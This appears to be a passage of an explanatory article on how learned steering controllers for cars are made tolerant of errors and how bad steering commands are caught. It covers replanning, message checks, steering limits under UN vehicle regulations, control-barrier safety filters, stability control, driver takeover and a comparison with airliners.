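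Normal performance probably also drops so little because the original controllers had a lot of room to improve. Adding a margin for error to an optimal controller can only reduce its normal performance, as it did in the variants of Doyle's example. A learned policy is rarely optimal, so training on recovery can improve its normal performance too.

### Does tolerance carry over to new disturbances?

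Tolerance to one kind of image disturbance carries over poorly to others. Xie and colleagues tested their three models on time-varying image noise, which they had left out of the training. The training changed each model's average success by less than one percentage point. It helped more with unfamiliar disturbances to the instructions, where OpenVLA's success rose from 44.9% to 55.8%.

Training a controller on action errors can make it less tolerant of other disturbances. In Guo and colleagues' tests, training π0 on worst-case action errors alone lowered its success with rotated images from 73.3% to 64.1%, and with shifted images from 74.6% to 63.2%. The full method raised success only from 37.1% to 40.8% when an outside force acted on the robot, a disturbance absent from training.

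The evidence of carry-over is better for methods that change how a controller responds to deviations. Dreamer V3 with the Lyapunov penalty was trained without sensor noise, but it handled that noise better than the ordinary version in four of six tasks and about equally well in the other two. This makes sense because a gust, a steering offset and a misread lane line can all push a car off centre, and the same correction brings it back.

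The openpilot model also improved on HUGSIM, a simulator that Gao, Liu and colleagues used neither for training nor for choosing the recipe. Its score rose from 0.18 to 0.46, but much of the gain came from completing routes on which the released model had stalled. On turns there, the retrained model still left the drivable area more often than the other two leading models.

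## What catches a bad action while the vehicle is moving?

Several layers of software and hardware can correct, weaken or block a bad steering command before it takes a car out of its lane. Some detect damaged or outdated commands, some limit how sharply the car can turn, and others respond once it starts to slide. Commands that look like ordinary driving but steer the car to the wrong place are the hardest to catch. The last safeguard is often the driver, who may not be able to react before the car leaves its lane.

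### Replanning and tracking

The planner in an automated car usually produces a new path several times a second, each from a new observation, so an error in one plan has little time to take effect. Suppose a car with a 3-metre wheelbase travels at 20 metres per second with a steering error of 0.2 degrees. Without tyre slip, it drifts 2 millimetres in 0.1 seconds, 6 centimetres in half a second and 23 centimetres in a full second. The drift grows with the square of the time, so planning ten times as often cuts the drift between plans to a hundredth.

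Replanning doesn't help if the planner misunderstands the scene, because it will probably make the same mistake in the next plan.

Planning also takes time, so a faster tracking controller steers the car along the latest plan until the next one is ready. In Lee and Kong's drifting simulations, planning took a median of 105 to 126 milliseconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels more than 2 metres. Their tracking controller predicted the car's motion three seconds ahead and chose the steering and wheel torque that would keep it closest to the plan. A large, slow network can therefore decide where to go while a smaller tracking controller corrects deviations from the plan, although the controller will follow a bad plan as accurately as a good one.

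Another controller can check whether the front wheels respond as expected. Iwai and colleagues run a model of the vehicle alongside the real one and use the difference between the two to correct the steering command. In simulation, the resistance to steering ranged from half to twice the model's value. The correction reduced the largest path error by more than 90% throughout this range, but tracking was good enough for practical use only when the resistance was within 25% of the model's value.

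### Is the command intact and up to date?

A drive-by-wire system steers a car by electronic command, sending the steering motor a stream of short messages. ROS's *Program Listing for File dispatch.hpp* gives the message format of one such system, in which each message includes a counter and a checksum. The four-bit counter runs from 0 to 15 and then starts again, so a skipped or repeated number reveals a lost or repeated message. The checksum is calculated from the rest of the message, so it usually no longer matches if interference changes part of the message. The checksum has eight bits, so about one randomly garbled message in 256 would still pass.

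The receiver needs a timeout to detect when messages stop arriving altogether. *openpilot Documentation* shows that the part of openpilot that reads messages from the car has settings for all of these checks.

These checks can confirm that a message is new, but the decision in it may still be old. If a program keeps copying an old turn command into new messages, every counter and checksum will be correct. For the steering system to catch an outdated command, like the one that steered TuSimple's truck into a barrier, the message must also include the time of the observation the command was based on. The system can then reject any command older than a set limit. If the limit is 0.1 seconds, a truck moving at 29 metres per second travels 2.9 metres before a command expires.

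The car also needs something to do after it rejects a command. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post on comma.ai's blog, doing nothing is always a safe option for a system supervised by a driver. But a driverless car can't just stop steering. If its wheels returned to straight ahead at 30 metres per second in a bend with a 500-metre radius, the car would use up its lane budget of 0.668 metres in less than 0.9 seconds. It needs a fallback plan it has already checked, such as following the lane while braking.

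### Limits on how hard a car may steer

A limiter reduces commands that would turn the car too sharply or too suddenly. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets such limits for systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises. It comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, whose vehicle rules many countries outside Europe also apply. For lane keeping, manufacturers may specify a maximum sideways acceleration of up to 3 metres per second squared for cars and vans, and up to 2.5 for buses and trucks. The sideways jerk, which is how fast this acceleration changes, may not exceed 5 metres per second cubed, averaged over half a second.

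Suppose a car is in the centre of its lane on a straight road when a fault steers it to one side as hard as these limits allow. The sideways acceleration reaches 3 metres per second squared after 0.6 seconds, by which time the car has moved 18 centimetres. The car uses up its lane budget after 0.94 seconds, and after 1.5 seconds it is 2.2 metres from the centre of the lane. The limits prevent a violent turn, but a fault can still take the car out of its lane.

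A fault in a bend can be worse. If the car must accelerate left at 2 metres per second squared to follow the road, and a faulty command may accelerate it right at up to 3, the car can accelerate outwards relative to the lane at up to 5. On ice, the tyres can provide only about 1 metre per second squared, so a command within the limit can still make the car slide.

openpilot has a similar limit. *Safety*, a page of comma.ai's documentation, states that the car needs 0.9 seconds of maximum steering to move one metre sideways. The company derives this figure from ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, the international standards for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. It corresponds to a constant sideways acceleration of about 2.5 metres per second squared.

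It also matters which part of the system enforces the limit. In the drive-by-wire message format, the sender can choose a maximum steering rate, and one setting removes the limit. If this were the only protection, a faulty sender could disable it. openpilot enforces its limits on a separate circuit board, the panda, between its main computer and the car. The board allows control commands only while cruise control is on and blocks them when the driver presses the brake. This protection does not depend on the neural network, so developers can replace the network without weakening the protection.

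The panda can prevent a sharp turn, but it can't make the car take a necessary action. If openpilot fails to brake for a stopped vehicle, as NHTSA suspects happened in the crashes it is investigating, limiting excessive commands won't help.

### The dispute over emergency swerves

Tight limits contain a faulty command but can also block an emergency swerve. The table compares the distance a car needs to stop with the distance it covers while moving two metres sideways. It assumes braking at 8 metres per second squared and ignores reaction time. The last column assumes a swerve with no limit on jerk and a sideways acceleration of 7 metres per second squared, close to what tyres can deliver on a dry road.

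| Speed | Stopping | Swerving within Regulation 171's limits | Swerving near the limit of grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6 m | 14 m | 8 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 29 m | 15 m |
| 30 m/s | 56 m | 43 m | 23 m |

In town, braking is usually the better choice, so tight steering limits do little harm. At motorway speed, even a gentle swerve takes less distance than stopping, and a hard swerve takes about half the distance of a gentle one. But swerving helps only if there is free space beside the car, and a swerve triggered by a false alarm creates a new danger.

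UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), which covers steering equipment, has separate rules for emergency steering. The system may intervene only if it detects a risk of collision, and it may not steer the car off the road or into another road user. It also may not cross a lane marking, except to return the car to its original lane if the car has begun to leave it. On a side with no marking, it may move the car at most 0.75 metres. Within these limits, the system can help the car avoid a vehicle drifting into its lane, but not an obstacle that blocks the whole lane.

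Bends have caused a similar disagreement. In 2020, the United Kingdom proposed letting lane-keeping systems exceed the maximum sideways acceleration when the car could not otherwise stay in its lane, for example in a tightening bend. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020) lists the proposal as superseded. At 30 metres per second, a bend with a 300-metre radius requires 3 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration. If the radius shrinks to 250 metres, the car needs 3.6, and a car held at 3 would use up its lane budget in about 1.5 seconds. The car could instead stay in its lane and within the limit by slowing to 27 metres per second. Regulation 171 takes this approach, requiring the system to be able to adapt its speed to the bend.

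Carmakers have also argued against requiring too much steering. A draft rule would have required lane-keeping systems in cars to be able to produce a sideways acceleration of at least 1 metre per second squared at 100 to 130 kilometres per hour. OICA, the international association of carmakers, proposed 0.8 instead, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Justification for an acceleration greater than 1.0 m/s²*. OICA argued that drivers would be less likely to rely too much on a weaker system, and that systems could meet the lower figure under all conditions. The short justification gives no measurements to support the claim about drivers.

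### Safety filters

A fixed limit treats a command the same way in the middle of the lane as at its edge. A safety filter also considers the car's position and changes a command only when necessary. Many safety filters use a control barrier function h, which is positive while the system is within its limits and zero at the edge. For lane keeping, h can be the distance between the car and the edge of the lane. The filter then chooses the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

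dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The left side is the rate at which the distance changes, and α determines how quickly the car may approach the edge. With α = 1 per second, the car may approach at no more than 0.6 metres per second when it is 0.6 metres from the edge, and 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.1 metres away. Even if the car always approaches the edge at the maximum allowed speed, its distance is h(0)·e^(−αt), which shrinks but never reaches zero.

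Steering adds a complication because it changes the car's sideways acceleration and affects its sideways speed only over time. A filter can handle this by applying the same idea twice. Let g = dh/dt + α·h, which is the car's margin below the maximum approach speed. The filter then requires

dg/dt ≥ −β·g

so that this margin never reaches zero either. Suppose α and β are both 1 per second, and a car 0.6 metres from the edge is approaching it at 0.5 metres per second. Then g is 0.1, and the condition requires the car to accelerate away from the edge at 0.4 metres per second squared or more. At 20 metres per second, with a 3-metre wheelbase and no tyre slip, this means steering at least 0.17 degrees away from the edge. If the controller proposes 0.3 degrees, the filter leaves the command alone. If it proposes driving straight ahead, the filter changes the command to 0.17 degrees.

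A larger α means fewer interventions but a harder correction later. At the maximum approach speed, the car must accelerate away from the edge at α²·h. At the centre of the lane, h is 0.668 metres, so the required acceleration is 0.67 metres per second squared for α = 1 and 6 for α = 3, twice Regulation 171's limit. On ice, where only about 1 metre per second squared is available, α can be at most about 1.2.

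### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the car starts within its limits and the filter's model correctly predicts how each action changes h. The sensors must also measure h correctly, the actuators must carry out the chosen action, and the filter must act often enough. There must always be at least one action that meets the condition.

If these assumptions fail, the car can cross the line, though small errors may take it only slightly over. In the simple version of the filter, suppose wind moves the car towards the line 0.1 metres per second faster than the model predicts. With α = 1, the car can then cross the line by up to 0.1 metres. If the camera places the line 20 centimetres too far out, the filter will let the car cross the real line by up to 20 centimetres. If the camera identifies the wrong line altogether, the filter will keep the car within the wrong lane.

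Sometimes no action satisfies every constraint, for example when an obstacle blocks the lane and the car can neither stop in time nor steer out of it. Lee and Kong handle such conflicts by letting the program violate constraints at a high penalty, so it always finds an answer. Their filter corrects whole plans instead of single commands. It checks the road edge, tyre grip, engine power and steering at points 0.1 seconds apart along the plan. A plan passes if it meets all the constraints after one second and none of them gets worse before then.

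The correction substantially reduced how often the simulated car left the track or spun. But even with the correction, the car left the track 21 times at the largest drift angle. The tyres were then close to their limit, where a small error in the model matters most.

A planner can also take safety limits into account from the start. *MPCFormer* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) plans lane changes in dense simulated traffic with a rule that excludes any plan predicted to cause a collision. It collided in 0.5% of runs, compared with 21.25% for a planner trained by reinforcement learning. The two planners also predict other drivers' reactions differently, so the rule may account for only part of the improvement. Some collisions still occurred, probably because other vehicles did not always move as predicted.

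### Stability control and backup steering

Electronic stability control (ESC) responds to what the car does after the wheels have turned. It calculates the yaw rate that the steering angle should produce and compares it with the measured rate. At 30 metres per second, a car with the Ioniq 5's understeer should turn at 5.6 degrees per second for each degree the front wheels are steered. If it turns faster, the rear is probably sliding outwards, and ESC brakes the outer front wheel to slow the rotation. If it turns more slowly, the front is probably sliding, and ESC usually brakes the inner rear wheel to help the car turn.

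NHTSA estimated in 2007 that electronic stability control (ESC) would prevent 34% of single-vehicle crashes involving cars and 59% of those involving SUVs. But ESC treats the steering angle as correct. In a slow lane drift, the car follows its steering angle, so ESC detects no error.

If the power steering fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still turn the wheels by hand. Steer-by-wire cars have no mechanical connection between the steering wheel and the front wheels, so they need electronic backup. Regulation 79 requires such a car to steer as well after most control system failures as it did before them. If the energy source for the steering control fails, the car must still be able to drive at least 24 figures of eight at 10 kilometres per hour, with loops 40 metres across. That is about 6 kilometres, or 36 minutes of almost constant turning. If the steering and brakes share an energy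 source and it fails, the steering has priority.

These requirements assume that no more than one part of the steering fails at a time. A shared software error could disable the main system and its backup together, so an identical backup computer adds less protection than it would if the two failed independently. In a driverless car, the backup system must also decide where to steer.

### How much can a driver catch?

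A driver can usually catch a slow drift but not a sharp steering fault that comes as a surprise. Suppose a fault produces a constant sideways acceleration a, and the driver reacts after t seconds by steering back at 3 metres per second squared. The car first moves a·t²/2 sideways and then needs another (a·t)²/6 to stop its sideways motion. To stay within the lane budget,

a·t²/2 + (a·t)²/6 ≤ 0.668 metres

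If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, *a* can be at most 0.51 metres per second squared, about a sixth of Regulation 171's limit. If a driver with both hands on the wheel reacts in half a second, *a* can be up to 2.8, close to the limit. A supervising driver's usefulness as a backup therefore depends heavily on attention and hand position.

Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to keep the system's actions controllable and to allow for the driver's reaction time "as relevant to the situation". They can do this by limiting the steering, adjusting the car's position in the lane or monitoring the driver. The car must check that the driver is still involved, for example from their hands or eyes, and must stop safely if the driver ignores its warnings. The regulation states that such monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver's attention has wandered. It also states that a better system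 may make drivers less vigilant, which can make them a less reliable backup.

The driver must also be able to overpower the system. Under Regulation 79, overriding a corrective or emergency steering action may take no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram object. openpilot returns control when the driver presses the brake or the cancel button.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane without constant supervision. When such a car asks the driver to take over, it normally has to keep driving for at least 10 seconds before it begins an emergency stop procedure, though it may begin at once after a severe failure. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 300 metres in 10 seconds. That may be enough time for a driver to prepare for roadworks ahead, but a bad steering command must be corrected much sooner, so the car has to catch such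 errors itself.

### Why slowing down helps

A slower car can tolerate a larger steering error. In the lane-drift calculation, slowing from 30 to 15 metres per second raises the tolerance from 0.075 to 0.30 degrees for a car without tyre slip, and from 0.13 to 0.36 degrees for one with the Ioniq's understeer. A slower car also covers less ground while its computer calculates a correction.

Slowing down can also make the feedback loop more stable. For the car that steers 0.3 degrees for each degree of heading error, slowing from 20 to 10 metres per second triples the delay margin, to about 1.2 seconds.

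Slowing down does not give the driver more time if a faulty command stays at the sideways acceleration limit. At lower speed, the same limit allows a larger steering angle, so the car can still leave its lane in 0.94 seconds. To gain time, the system would have to lower the acceleration limit as well. Slowing down still shortens the distance travelled and makes any collision less severe.

Many backup plans end by stopping the car. The options discussed for the new UN rules on automated driving included stopping in the lane or on the shoulder, leaving the motorway, and driving to the nearest parking space, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A car that has stopped in a motorway lane can't veer out of it, but other drivers may hit it. The safer choice depends on whether the car can still steer and detect its surroundings well enough to go further.

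### Standards and regulations

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for hazards caused by faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard from A to D based on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the driver could prevent it. A D rating requires the strictest development and testing, and unintended full steering at motorway speed would normally receive one. NHTSA has applied this kind of analysis to automated lane centring, and comma.ai says it follows the standard's guidelines.

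ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a camera system mistaking a tar seam for a lane line or a steering policy drifting because it never learned to recover. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions such as a jammed steering motor. Both standards require manufacturers to identify hazards and justify their own measures, but neither sets a universal maximum steering angle. The UN regulations contain more specific figures.

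| UN regulation | What it covers | Selected requirements | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 79 | Steering equipment and some steering assistance | Lane keeping in cars at up to 3 m/s², and at most 50 N to override corrective steering | In force in several versions |
| No. 157 | Automated lane keeping without constant supervision | Originally up to 60 km/h, later up to 130 km/h, and normally 10 seconds to take over | In force |
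| No. 171 | Steering and speed assistance with supervision | Up to 3 m/s² for cars and 2.5 m/s² for heavy vehicles, and jerk up to 5 m/s³ | In force since September 2024 |
| No. 185 | Automated driving systems | A safety case and a safety management system | Awaiting final adoption |

These requirements can change with each amendment. The Council of the EU lists changes to Regulations 79, 157 and 171 among the proposals for a UN vote in June 2026. Different versions of Regulation 79 remain in use, and the one that applies to a car depends on when and where the manufacturer obtained approval.

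At the same June meeting, UNECE's vehicle forum approved Regulation 185, the first international regulation for driverless systems, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries and organisations object. The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

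Regulation 185 requires manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. A parallel set of global rules also calls for tests in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, followed by monitoring after sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A safety case can cover situations where no fixed steering limit would be suitable, but it relies more on its assessors' judgement.

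### What airliners do differently

Many modern airliners have flight-envelope protection, which limits commands that could stall or overload the aircraft. Airbus uses hard limits, so in normal operation the pilot of an A320 cannot bank beyond 67 degrees or exceed 2.5 g with the flaps up, however far they move the sidestick. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier near the limits, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed them. As in the dispute over emergency swerves, the disagreement is over whether a faulty or panicked command is more dangerous than a limit that blocks a necessary one.

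Like a safety filter, flight-envelope protection depends on its sensors. In October 2008, the flight computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 misinterpreted faulty data about the angle of the airflow and twice pushed the nose down in cruise, injuring more than 100 people. The aircraft lost about 200 metres of altitude in the first dive. The crew had room to recover because they were flying at 11,000 metres, whereas a car in the middle of its lane has less than a metre to spare.
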